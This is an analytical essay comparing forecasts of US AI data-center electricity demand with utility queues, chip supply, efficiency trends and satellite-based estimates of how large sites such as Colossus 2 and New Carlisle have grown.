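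Lovins wrote his 2025 paper to warn that utilities might waste hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants for AI. He argues that nobody can forecast AI's electricity use with confidence because it is the product of two very uncertain quantities:

AI electricity use = amount of AI work × electricity per unit of work

He estimates that the electricity needed per unit of work could fall by about 75% a year. At that rate, AI work would have to quadruple every year, or grow about a thousandfold in five years, just to keep electricity use constant. A conventional power plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay back its cost, so anyone building one for AI would be betting on decades of such growth.

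The 75% figure is an estimate of what is physically possible, and actual progress may be slower. It comes from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 1999 saw room for a trillionfold gain in efficiency by about 2035, half from hardware and half from software. Lovins estimates that a millionfold gain remained in 2025, or fourfold a year for ten years. But according to the chip data in his paper, Nvidia's 2024 chips used 1/31 as much energy for the same work as its 2020 chips, an improvement of only about 2.4-fold a year. Better software adds to this, but AI companies have so far used efficiency gains to do more computing.

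Efficiency gains have limited data centers' electricity use before. According to Lovins, the computing services they provided worldwide grew by 550% in the years up to 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%. Operators can't repeat some of those savings. In 2007, large data centers used 150 units of electricity for cooling for every 100 used by their servers, and by 2024 that had fallen to 56. Cutting it to 10, as some sites already have, would reduce total use by about 30%, but operators could make that cut only once.

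Lovins also doubts that AI companies will earn enough to pay for what they are building. He cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital and Michael Liebreich, founder of the research firm BloombergNEF. They foresaw a revenue gap of about $500 billion for each year that investment kept growing at its late-2024 pace. *AI: Does not compute* (Lovins and Locke, 2026) adds that big technology companies borrowed more in 11 weeks than in the previous three years combined. John Q uses OpenAI's 2025 accounts to argue in *AI Electricity use* (2026) that current AI use needs little electricity and that this would remain true at high but plausible growth rates, whereas the growth needed to justify the companies' valuations is "staggering".

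This is a serious objection, because a data center that cannot pay its bills will eventually close or go unfinished. But the effect on electricity use could take years to appear, since companies will keep running chips they already own as long as the revenue covers the power bill. Lovins's case also relies on a low opinion of the technology. He wrote that language models do not reason and that recent years had brought no significant technical breakthroughs, but progress since then has made both claims outdated.

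### Electricity use since Lovins wrote

In May 2025, Lovins wrote that growth from AI was barely visible in national electricity statistics. He thought data centers could plausibly account for about a quarter of US demand growth over the rest of the decade. By his own figures, their share was already roughly a third in 2024. Data centers used 29 TWh more that year than in 2023, while national use grew by 80 TWh after an adjustment for weather, or 92 TWh with rooftop solar included. Berkeley Lab's estimates imply a share of roughly 36% in 2025 and, if EIA's October forecast is right, about 75% in 2026.

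Lovins was right that national growth is modest, at a little over 2% a year, and that most of it comes from a few places. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) compares four Ohio utilities and finds significant growth since 2019 at only one, AEP Ohio. He adds that many states have seen no growth.

Data centers' electricity use is growing much faster than the national total. S&P Global (2026) reports that the grid power supplied to US data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, rose 25% in 2025 to about 64.4 GW. In June of that year, its analysts had forecast 58 GW. These figures are probably closer to peak demand than to average use, because a constant 64.4 GW would consume 564 TWh a year, far more than other estimates for 2025. Lovins had cited as plausible Liebreich's estimate of about 30 GW of US growth by 2030, but by S&P's count, data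 centers added about 13 GW in 2025 alone.

### How one project becomes several requests

The evidence for inflated request lists is stronger. Levy (2025) reported for the Associated Press that, by November 2025, lawmakers and regulators were asking whether utilities had based their forecasts on data centers that would never be built.

A developer who plans to open a data center in 2030 applies to a utility for a connection. The utility puts the application in a queue, studies what new equipment the site would need, and may include the site in its demand forecast. Developers can build a data center in two or three years, often faster than a utility can supply the power, and many locations would suit them. So they have good reason to apply to several utilities and accept the best offer.

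Applying for a grid connection costs little because the binding contract comes later. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains that developers decide whether to sign only after the utility tells them what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. A former Texas regulator compared applying to buying an option, saying that developers will keep buying places in the queue as long as a place costs less than the chance of using it is worth.

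Several developers may also be competing for the same tenant. Meta's former energy strategy director said technology companies receive several bids for the same project. Suppose a company needs one 500 MW data center, three developers hope to build it, and each applies to two utilities. Together the utilities would have 3 GW of requests for 0.5 GW of demand. Utilities can't easily spot the duplicates, because developers rarely disclose their alternative sites. In a federal case, public interest groups complained that PJM had no way to check whether a project on one utility's list was also on another's.

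Some applicants have no plans for a data center. Lovins describes landowners who request power hoping to sell their property to a data center company.

Guesses about how inflated the requests are vary widely. A former Google engineering director estimated that there are five to ten times as many requests as data centers under construction. Utilities' own figures also show large gaps between requests and firmer numbers, which the table compares. The data for AEP, a utility active in 11 states, comes from S&P Global, and RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* is the source for the other two.

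| Utility | Requests | Firmer figure |
|---|---|---|
| AEP, October 2025 | 190 GW | 24 GW of customer commitments by 2030 |
| AEP Ohio, before and after its 2025 tariff | 30 GW | 5.6 GW of new contracts |
| Georgia Power, May 2026 | 68 GW by 2032 | About 8 GW past early technical review |

AEP Ohio's list of projects seeking power fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after state regulators approved stricter terms in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The terms required developers to prove they could pay, charged them nonrefundable study fees and penalized them for breaking a contract. Some of the other 17 GW may have been real projects that developers took to states with easier terms. AEP Ohio also had 12.2 GW under contract before the change, more than its typical peak demand of 10.5 GW.

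Completed data centers also tend to open late and use less power than their developers requested. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that the data centers among them reached about half of their requested load. ERCOT now builds both findings into its adjusted forecast, which counts only 37% of the load customers requested for 2030.

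Most utilities have much less evidence. They often multiply the size of an early request by the probability that the developer will go ahead, but *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) points out that many of these facilities are too new to have a track record.

Utilities may also be reluctant to question high forecasts. A regulated utility that owns power plants earns a return on what it builds, and its other customers may have to pay if the expected data centers never arrive. Regulators can weaken this incentive by refusing to pass on the cost of imprudent projects. London Economics made this argument in a report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has challenged permits for gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site and so had its own interest in lower forecasts. But Microsoft, a major builder of data centers, raised a similar concern in 2024 when it urged Georgia's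 regulators to base near-term decisions mainly on mature projects with firm commitments.

### Adding up the utilities' forecasts

Utilities already discount most requests. AEP's queue alone was twice the roughly 90 GW of data center growth that utilities nationwide forecast for 2025 to 2030. That total comes from *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies. It combines the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators, plus some later updates. The forecast five-year growth in national peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025, and data centers accounted for about 55% of the 2025 figure.

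The authors compared the 90 GW with two lower estimates. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW of new demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments, and the tracking firm Cleanview had counted about 60 GW of data centers due to open by 2029. The authors concluded that utilities were overestimating data center growth by about 25 GW, or 40%.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. TD Cowen made its projection in May 2024, before much of the recent boom, and Cleanview may not know about every project. Utility forecasts can also be too low. In 2022, utilities expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but in their 2025 forecasts they put the increase at 25 GW. PacifiCorp, a western utility, leaves new data centers out of its forecast because it expects them to supply their own power.

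The utilities' forecasts of energy look more doubtful than their forecasts of peak demand. The energy forecasts add up to an extra 1,394 TWh of annual use by 2030, which means average demand would rise by 96% as much as peak demand. Large data centers in Virginia average 82% of their peak. Some of the difference comes from customers who use more electricity outside peak hours, such as for winter heating, but Wilson, Meyer and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume data centers run at close to full power all year. If a data center peaks at half its requested load, as in Texas, and averages 82% of that peak, as in Virginia, its average use is about 41% of what its developer requested, not far from Berkeley Lab's estimate of 50%.

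In early 2026, Grid Strategies presented the same comparison, with unchanged numbers, at an event held by NASEO, the association of state energy officials, although market forecasts had begun to rise. In June 2025, S&P's analysts had expected data centers' grid power to grow by about 59 GW between 2025 and 2030, in line with the two lower estimates. By April 2026 they expected 119 GW, well above the utilities' 90 GW. Berkeley Lab's 2026 projection, which relies on chip shipments, is still lower than the utilities' figure. It projects that average use will grow by about 47 GW over the same period, or about 58 GW of peak demand if data centers average 82% of their peak. The 90 GW may therefore be too high, but it is no longer higher than every market estimate.

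Many projects will probably be late, whichever total is right. A May 2026 JPMorgan analysis, cited by RMI, found that construction had not started on more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. Delays like these reduce demand in 2027, but the same sites could still be running by 2030.

### Checking forecasts against chip supply

A data center needs chips before it can use much electricity, so chip production limits how fast demand can grow. London Economics International tested forecasts from US grid operators and utilities against this limit by comparing its estimate of the AI chips the new data centers would need with expected growth in world production. Filling every data center in the forecasts would take 90% of the additional chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2030. The United States accounts for less than half of world demand for chips, and other countries are expanding too. Half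 of the new chips would fill only about 56% of the forecast capacity.

The US share of AI chips may be higher than its share of all chips. The US had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If it received 75% of the new chips, companies could fill 83% of the forecast capacity. The result also depends on how much power each chip uses. Newer chips draw more power, so it takes fewer of them to use the same amount of electricity, as Berkeley Lab's revised projection showed.

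Rhodium Group, a research firm, also finds that methods based on connection requests overestimate demand compared with those based on hardware shipments. But it notes that newer estimates tend to be higher than older ones, which would be surprising if forecasters were only correcting for exaggerated requests.

### When forecasters expected too little

Berkeley Lab made the opposite mistake in 2016, when it expected data centers' electricity use to stay nearly flat. Data Center Dynamics reports that use in 2018 was higher than in any of the lab's scenarios because the researchers had not foreseen the growth of AI servers. The lab later estimated that use roughly tripled between 2014 and 2023. Forecasters who concluded from the internet scare that efficiency would offset growth would have badly underestimated AI's electricity use.

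The two errors also had different causes. Mills overestimated how much electricity computers were already using, which other researchers could check by measuring the equipment. Berkeley Lab failed to anticipate a new kind of machine. Koomey argued in 2000 that researchers should count the devices in use, measure their power and estimate how heavily people use them. Berkeley Lab now uses broadly the same approach and projects rapid growth. Koomey co-wrote the lab's 2024 report, so his skepticism about "explosive" national growth does not mean he expects data centers to stop growing.

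### Which forecasts the doubts affect

Koomey directs much of his criticism at local forecasts. Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, summarizes advice to regulators that he wrote with the group GridLab, including a warning that duplicate requests may lead them to overestimate demand. His earlier guide, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), received funding from Nvidia, which might want people to worry less about the power its chips use. Even so, the evidence from Ohio and Texas supports his warning.

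Duplicate requests cannot inflate a count of buildings under construction or of chips shipped, since a manufacturer ships each chip only once. They could affect EPRI's scenarios through sites that developers have only announced, though EPRI leaves out most of those in early planning. Forecasts based on shipments could still be too high if buyers cut back their later orders. A building under construction is harder to cancel than a chip order, but its owner may take years to fill it with chips.

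Aschenbrenner's forecast of 100 GW for a single training cluster and Epoch AI's of 4 to 16 GW both start from the growth in training compute rather than from connection requests, so correcting the list of proposed projects would not change them. Lovins's doubts about revenue are a stronger objection to these forecasts, because a company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars or more to build even one such cluster.

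## The forecasts compared on one scale

Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI forecast the power of a single cluster or training run, whereas Berkeley Lab forecast the yearly energy use of all US data centers. To make the forecasts comparable, the table converts the power figures to yearly energy. It includes Aschenbrenner's 100 GW, both ends of Epoch AI's range, and 10 GW, which is near the middle of that range. Shares of generation are percentages of the 4,539 TWh that EIA forecasts for 2026.

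| Cluster | Average power as a share of full power | Energy in a year | Share of US generation in 2026 | Share of Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 100% | 35 TWh | 0.8% | 5% |
| 10 GW | 100% | 88 TWh | 1.9% | 13% |
| 16 GW | 100% | 140 TWh | 3.1% | 22% |
| 100 GW | 100% | 876 TWh | 19% | 135% |
| 100 GW | 80% | 701 TWh | 15% | 108% |

One 100 GW cluster at full power would use more electricity than Smith and colleagues project for all US data centers combined, even at their upper bound of 843 TWh. A cluster of 4 to 16 GW would use 5% to 22% of the electricity in their reference case.

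The cluster would exceed the upper bound of 843 TWh only if its average power stayed above 96% of its maximum. It would exceed the reference case at anything above 74%. Large data centers in Virginia average 82% of their peak, so the cluster would probably use more than the reference case but less than the upper bound. At 50% it would use only 438 TWh, but that rate is the share of their grid connection capacity that data centers use, while Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is the power the cluster itself would draw.

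These totals are for a cluster over a whole year. A 16 GW training run that lasted 200 days would use about 77 TWh. EPRI expects owners to give a cluster other work between runs because the hardware is too expensive to leave idle.

Epoch AI's upper figures are also hard to fit into Berkeley Lab's reference case. Smith and colleagues assign 20% of AI server power in 2030 to training, or an average of 9 to 15 GW for all US training, including cooling. A 4 GW cluster would fit easily, but a 10 GW cluster would take most or all of that power, and a 16 GW cluster would exceed it. The larger clusters would fit if companies devoted more of their computing to developing models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI power. If training and experiments kept their two-thirds share, they would draw about 31 GW in the reference case, enough for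 a 16 GW cluster and some smaller ones.

A more recent forecast also reaches 100 GW, but for all US AI data centers combined. Ostrovsky (2026), in the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that they could need this much by the end of the decade if the trend continues, and that a single training run could need 10 GW. If the 100 GW is capacity, as in most of Epoch AI's national figures, the forecast is compatible with Berkeley Lab's. The AI servers in Berkeley Lab's reference case would use about 405 TWh with cooling, or 46% of what 100 GW would use at full power.

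### The effect of chip efficiency

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is 100 million H100-equivalents at a constant 1 kilowatt each, but AI chips have been getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the computing done per watt by leading chips has doubled every two years. If that continued from 2024 to 2030, the same 100 million H100-equivalents would need:

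100 GW ÷ 1.4⁶ = 13 GW

This is within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 16 GW, although the cluster does as much computing as Aschenbrenner's. Six years is a reasonable period because the H100 came out in late 2022 and filled the largest clusters about two years later, so a 2030 cluster would probably use chips from around 2028.

The starting value is more doubtful, because Aschenbrenner had already rounded 1,400 watts down to 1,000 to allow for better chips. Dividing his figure by further efficiency gains therefore counts some of the improvement twice. The table shows the result for both starting values.

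| Efficiency gain each year | Total gain, 2024–2030 | 100 million H100-equivalents, starting from 1,000 watts | Starting from 1,400 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 GW | 140 GW |
| 26% | 4.0-fold | 25 GW | 35 GW |
| 33% | 5.5-fold | 18 GW | 25 GW |
| 40% | 7.5-fold | 13 GW | 19 GW |
| 52% | 12.3-fold | 8 GW | 11 GW |

The 26% rate comes from Epoch AI's broader sample of chips, and 33% and 52% are the low and high values in its power forecast. None of these rates puts the cluster near 100 GW.

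Longer-term evidence supports rates in this range. EPRI reports that computers have become 30% to 55% more energy-efficient each year since 1950, and it does not expect physical limits to stop the improvement for at least another decade. Google's sixth-generation AI chip was 67% more efficient than a version released about a year earlier. Nvidia's recent gains have been slower. If the power per H100-equivalent kept falling at the rate Dean expects from 2024 to 2027, the cluster would need 30 GW in 2030.

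Aschenbrenner expected cooling, networking and storage to limit the gains. If they always needed 700 watts per H100-equivalent, the cluster would draw at least 70 GW however good the chips became. But chips that use less power give off less heat, so they need less cooling. EPRI assumes that the power for cooling, networking and storage stays proportional to the power the chips use. That may be slightly optimistic, since Epoch AI found in December 2025 that chips accounted for only about 40% of the power in AI data centers. Using that share raises the 19 GW in the table to 23 GW.

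More efficient chips explain more than half of the gap between the two forecasts, and a smaller cluster explains the rest. Epoch AI starts from 80 MW in 2025, equivalent to about 53,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each. Under its middle assumptions, a cluster's computing capacity grows about 3.65-fold a year and reaches 35 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The cluster then needs 9 GW, or about 260 watts per H100-equivalent. At 260 watts each, Aschenbrenner's 100 million would need 26 GW. Better chips therefore divide his figure by almost four, and the smaller cluster divides it by almost three again. The cluster is smaller because Epoch AI starts from a lower point in 2025, even though it expects faster growth in computing capacity than Aschenbrenner does.

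### More computing for the same power

Aschenbrenner says in *Situational Awareness* that companies would use better chips to get more computing from the same power. EPRI concedes that this could happen, especially if power supply limits the size of training runs. It sees companies' near-term plans for larger sites as some evidence that power supply is not yet the limit.

With chips 7.5 times as efficient, a 100 GW cluster would contain about 750 million H100-equivalents. To reach that size from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, clusters would have to grow 4.4-fold a year, compared with 3.2-fold in Aschenbrenner's table. If training runs also became 10% to 20% longer each year, as Epoch AI assumes, training compute would grow 4.9-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has historically grown 4.2-fold a year, with an upper limit of 4.9-fold.

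Money is a bigger problem. Aschenbrenner's price of about $1 trillion for 100 million H100-equivalents already assumes that computing gets cheaper. At that price, 750 million would cost $7.5 trillion, nearly as much as the $8 trillion he expected the whole world to invest in AI in 2030. At Stargate's announced cost per watt, they would cost $5.7 trillion. A company with $1 trillion to spend could buy less than 18 GW at Stargate's price, which is close to the power that 100 million H100-equivalents would need if efficiency improved by 33% to 40% a year.

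His reply is therefore convincing only if companies run short of power before they run short of money. If the budget is fixed at $1 trillion, more energy-efficient chips reduce the power the cluster needs, unless they also make computing much cheaper. Some improvements would both save energy and lower the cost of computing. EPRI notes that training with 8-bit numbers increases computing per chip as well as per watt, so companies might use it to train larger models rather than to save power.

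### National growth in electricity use

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. They rely on NERC's forecast, in which other uses grow by 926 TWh from 2024 to 2030. National use would then rise by about 5% a year. The table compares this with three other possibilities, which all keep Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for data centers. The last also adds a 100 GW cluster.

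| Electricity use outside data centers | Total use in 2030 | Growth per year from 2024 | Data centers' share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 926 TWh, as NERC's forecast implies | 5,470 TWh | 5.0% | 12% |
| Grows by 49 TWh a year, its approximate pace in 2025 and 2026 | 4,830 TWh | 2.8% | 13% |
| Stays flat | 4,540 TWh | 1.8% | 14% |
| Stays flat, with an extra 100 GW cluster | 5,420 TWh | 4.8% | 28% |

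Data centers have a lower share in the first row, which has by far the fastest national growth. They add the same 457 TWh in each of the first three rows, so their share is a poor guide to how much new supply the country needs. The single cluster in the last row would add almost as much demand as all the growth outside data centers in NERC's forecast.

Even the 1.8% rate would be well above the average annual growth of the 2000s and 2010s, which Wilson and colleagues put at 0.8% and 0.2%. Growth averaged 7.4% a year in the 1960s, 4.2% in the 1970s, 3.0% in the 1980s and 2.4% in the 1990s. A rate of 1.8% would therefore be slower than in the 1990s, while 5% would be faster than in the 1970s.

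The 5% rate means adding about 230 TWh every year, twice the increase in 2025. If other uses stayed flat, data centers would add 76 TWh a year, which is less than total demand grew in 2025.

Actual demand is well behind the 5% path. It rose by 116 TWh in 2025, and EIA's October forecast implies a rise of about 90 TWh in 2026. Demand would now have to grow more than 6% a year to reach 5,470 TWh in 2030. EIA's November outlook has generation rising only 1.2% in 2027. If demand also grows 1.2% that year, it would have to grow about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach 5,470 TWh. The flat case has been too low so far. Subtracting Berkeley Lab's estimates for data centers from total demand leaves growth of 97 TWh in all other uses over 2025 and 2026, though hot weather accounts for some of that.

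The 926 TWh probably includes some data centers. Smith and colleagues warn that their calculation assumes NERC counts the same data center use as they do, and NERC probably does not. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) attributes most of the growth in North American demand over the next ten years to data centers. It collects forecasts that utilities made in mid-2025. In Berkeley Lab's calculation, data centers account for only a third of US growth through 2030. The periods and areas differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

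*Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) finds that the US part of the forecast includes about 90 GW of data center growth from 2025 to 2030. These added data centers would use 646 TWh a year at 82% of peak and 788 TWh at full power. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data centers add only 415 TWh over the same period. On these figures, about 230 to 370 TWh of the 926 TWh would be data center use that Berkeley Lab does not project. The 926 TWh also includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out of its data center total. Brooks and colleagues put mining growth in Texas at about 7 GW.

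They wrote their review for four environmental groups and argue that utilities have overestimated demand, partly by counting the same project more than once. In its assessment, NERC responds to this kind of criticism by saying that utilities count data centers only after developers have made commitments that justify grid studies. NERC expects the resulting forecasts to be lower than the technology industry's own.

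Without the extra data centers, other uses would still have to add 550 to 700 TWh by 2030, about twice their recent pace. Some of that growth looks doubtful. Brooks and colleagues point out that the Texas forecast includes 8 to 9 GW of plants that make hydrogen with electricity, although the whole country had only 0.116 GW in 2024. Congress has since shortened the period for new plants to qualify for the hydrogen tax credit and ended or restricted credits for electric vehicles and heat pumps.

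## How large AI data centers have become, and whether training can be split between them

The cluster forecasts for the early years can now be checked, because a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Companies rarely publish the capacity of their sites, so most public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from satellite images and documents. It covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other losses. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1,246 MW of IT power by late 2026. The record in August 2024 was 237 MW.

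### Estimating a site's power from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find a site, usually through news reports or company announcements, and then look for three things in satellite images: cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the researchers worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and its number of fans. They then calculate:

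IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. For example, one of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, which gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW under the formula. Converting the towers' water flow, listed in a permit, gives almost the same figure.

If the number of chips is known, the researchers prefer a second method:

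IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. A stock market filing by SpaceX, whose AI division SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns Colossus 2, listed groups of chips at the site with about 210, 220 and 400 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets these figures as server power. Multiplying their total of 830 MW by the last factor, 1.14, gives the June 2026 estimate of 946 MW. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1.3 GW of generating capacity at the site, which is what 946 MW of IT power would need at a peak PUE of 1.4.

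Air quality permits help in estimating how much power a site still under construction will need, because they list its backup generators. Owners have often sized these generators to power the whole site, though less often at the largest sites.

Epoch AI's estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 710 and 1,400 MW. The error can be larger when the researchers misidentify equipment. They once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The one building now operating there has an estimated 369 MW.

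Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is harder to measure because it has no external cooling equipment. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running there, which is consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI had already counted as open. But nobody has confirmed the campus's latest increase, from 910 to 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the increase to October 19, using a rule of thumb that buildings open about five months after their roofs are finished. It added four months because some equipment was incomplete. The most recent detailed image is from June. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth when Epoch AI expected it to be the first site to reach a gigawatt.

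### The record for one site

The table lists each record since mid-2024 and the largest expansions that owners plan through mid-2028. All figures are IT power.

| Date | Site | Owner | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 626 MW |
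| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW |
| March 2028 (planned) | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW |

Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Power grew 2.3-fold a year over a similar period. These rates imply that computing per watt rose about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI finds for the chips themselves.

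Aschenbrenner assumed that clusters would grow 3.2-fold a year in H100-equivalents, and the largest sites have so far grown at almost exactly that rate. But he wrongly assumed that their power would grow just as fast.

### How the forecasts have done

His 100 GW figure and most of the other forecasts include cooling, so they should be compared with facility power. By Epoch AI's standard ratios, New Carlisle has about 1.2 GW of facility power and Colossus 2 has about 1.7 GW.

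| Forecast for the largest cluster or site | Actual or planned facility power |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 1 GW in 2026 | 1.2–1.7 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: about 1 GW in late 2026, if 300 MW in March 2025 doubled every year | 1.2–1.7 GW |
| RAND: up to 1 GW in one place by 2028 | Passed 1 GW around March 2026 |
| Anthropic: 2 GW in 2027 | 2.1 GW planned at Colossus 2 |
| Anthropic: 5 GW in 2028 | 2.7 GW planned at Fairwater Wisconsin |
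| Aschenbrenner: 10 GW in 2028 | 2.7 GW planned at Fairwater Wisconsin |

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was about right, perhaps slightly low. He was also close on computing capacity. He expected a million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million. RAND's forecast and the supercomputer trend were too low.

The forecasts for 2028 look much too high. Fairwater's planned 2,263 MW of IT power is less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW, and its facility power is just over a quarter. In *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), Epoch AI expects the finished site to hold 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a little under half the 10 million he forecast. Each H100-equivalent would need about 600 watts instead of 1,000.

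AI 2027 was more accurate about companies' total power capacity than these forecasts were about the size of sites in 2028. Its fictional leading company has 2 GW in late 2025, when OpenAI had 1.9 GW. The fictional company has 6 GW at the end of 2026, and outside estimates for that date are 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Extending the record to 2030

Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the six records from August 2024 to June 2026 and found that the largest site's IT power doubled every ten months. With so few points, the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 13 months. At ten months per doubling, the largest site's IT power would double five times in the roughly 50 months from October 2026 to the end of 2030, from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW to 33 GW.

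A simpler method compares only the first record with the one set in October 2026. The record rose from 237 to 1,037 MW in a little over 26 months, doubling every 12.4 months on average. At that rate, the largest site would reach about 17 GW at the end of 2030, half of what the other method gives.

The two rates differ because growth came in a burst. The record rose by 17% in the first six months, more than tripled in the next 13, and rose by only 14% between March and October 2026. Epoch AI's curve gives heavy weight to the fast middle period and stops before October, while the simpler method includes both slow periods in full. The latest figure for Colossus 2 raises both results. The table uses an assumed date of about the start of December for that figure, and adds a projection from the plans for 2028.

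| Starting point | Doubling time | IT power of the largest site at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,037 MW in October 2026 | 10 months | 33 GW |
| 1,037 MW in October 2026 | 12.4 months | 17 GW |
| 1,246 MW in December 2026 | 10 months | 37 GW |
| 1,246 MW in December 2026 | 11.7 months | 23 GW |
| 2,263 MW in May 2028, as planned | 20 months | 7 GW |

Epoch AI found the 20-month doubling time in the last row when it fitted the planned sites separately from the completed ones. The highest projection is 37 GW, or 44 to 52 GW with cooling, which is about half of Aschenbrenner's 100 GW. The largest site would have to grow almost fourfold a year to get from Fairwater's planned 2.7 GW in May 2028 to 100 GW at the end of 2030.

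The upper rows also imply very high costs. Epoch AI now estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips, so a 33 GW site would cost about $1.3 trillion. A 17 GW site would cost about $650 billion, which is most of the $750 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on all its computing through 2030.

### Why the plans for 2028 fall below the trend

Extending Epoch AI's fitted curve to May 2028 gives about 4.6 GW, twice the planned size of Fairwater. The difference may mean little, because annual growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold when the researchers allowed for errors in their dates and power estimates. At the slower rates, the 2028 plans would be on trend.

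Some sites may also be missing from the list. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only after construction has started, so most of its coverage extends only two or three years ahead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) puts the median time from land clearing to 1 GW at two to two and a half years. A typical site that reaches 1 GW by May 2028 would therefore already be under construction.

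SpaceXAI added capacity at Colossus 2 faster than Amazon did at New Carlisle or Microsoft did at Fairwater. SpaceXAI started with an existing building, began clearing land beside it in February 2025, and had 946 MW of IT power less than 16 months later. Amazon took 25 months from when it began clearing land to reach 910 MW. Microsoft took 33 months to open a single 369 MW building.

A site missing from the list could still set the record in 2028, but it would need both that speed and several gigawatts of capacity. The list is much less useful for the end of 2030, since a company could break ground in 2028 and still finish in time. Owners can also enlarge existing sites. The estimate of New Carlisle's capacity in 2028 comes from a permit filed only in May 2026. Meta's 7.5 GW plan for Hyperion and the 10 GW campus that OpenAI has agreed to lease are both far larger than any capacity listed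 for 2028.

Some evidence also points to a real slowdown. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW at the Wisconsin site by late 2027, in four very large buildings. Microsoft has since redesigned the site, and the estimate is now about 2.7 GW of facility power in May 2028, across 11 buildings. That is nearly a fifth less power, roughly half a year later.

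### How the 2025 opening dates held up

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The right-hand column shows later estimates, converted from IT power to facility power.

| Site | Forecast date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | About 1.1 GW in March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About 1.3 GW in June |
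| Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026, "borderline" | About 0.8 GW in late 2026 |
| Meta's Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW in late 2026 |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | About 1.2 GW in November |

Three of the sites reached 1 GW two to four months late, within the six-month margin that Epoch AI gives for its dates. The other two had not reached it by late 2026. The result for Prometheus depends partly on which buildings are counted. Epoch AI stopped counting several of them in April, after an industry expert said that the AI chips were in other buildings.

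The misses are all delays, so it is reasonable to expect the 2028 dates to slip by a few months too. One cause may be Epoch AI's usual forecasting rule, which assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. A building can look finished from above well before its chips are running.

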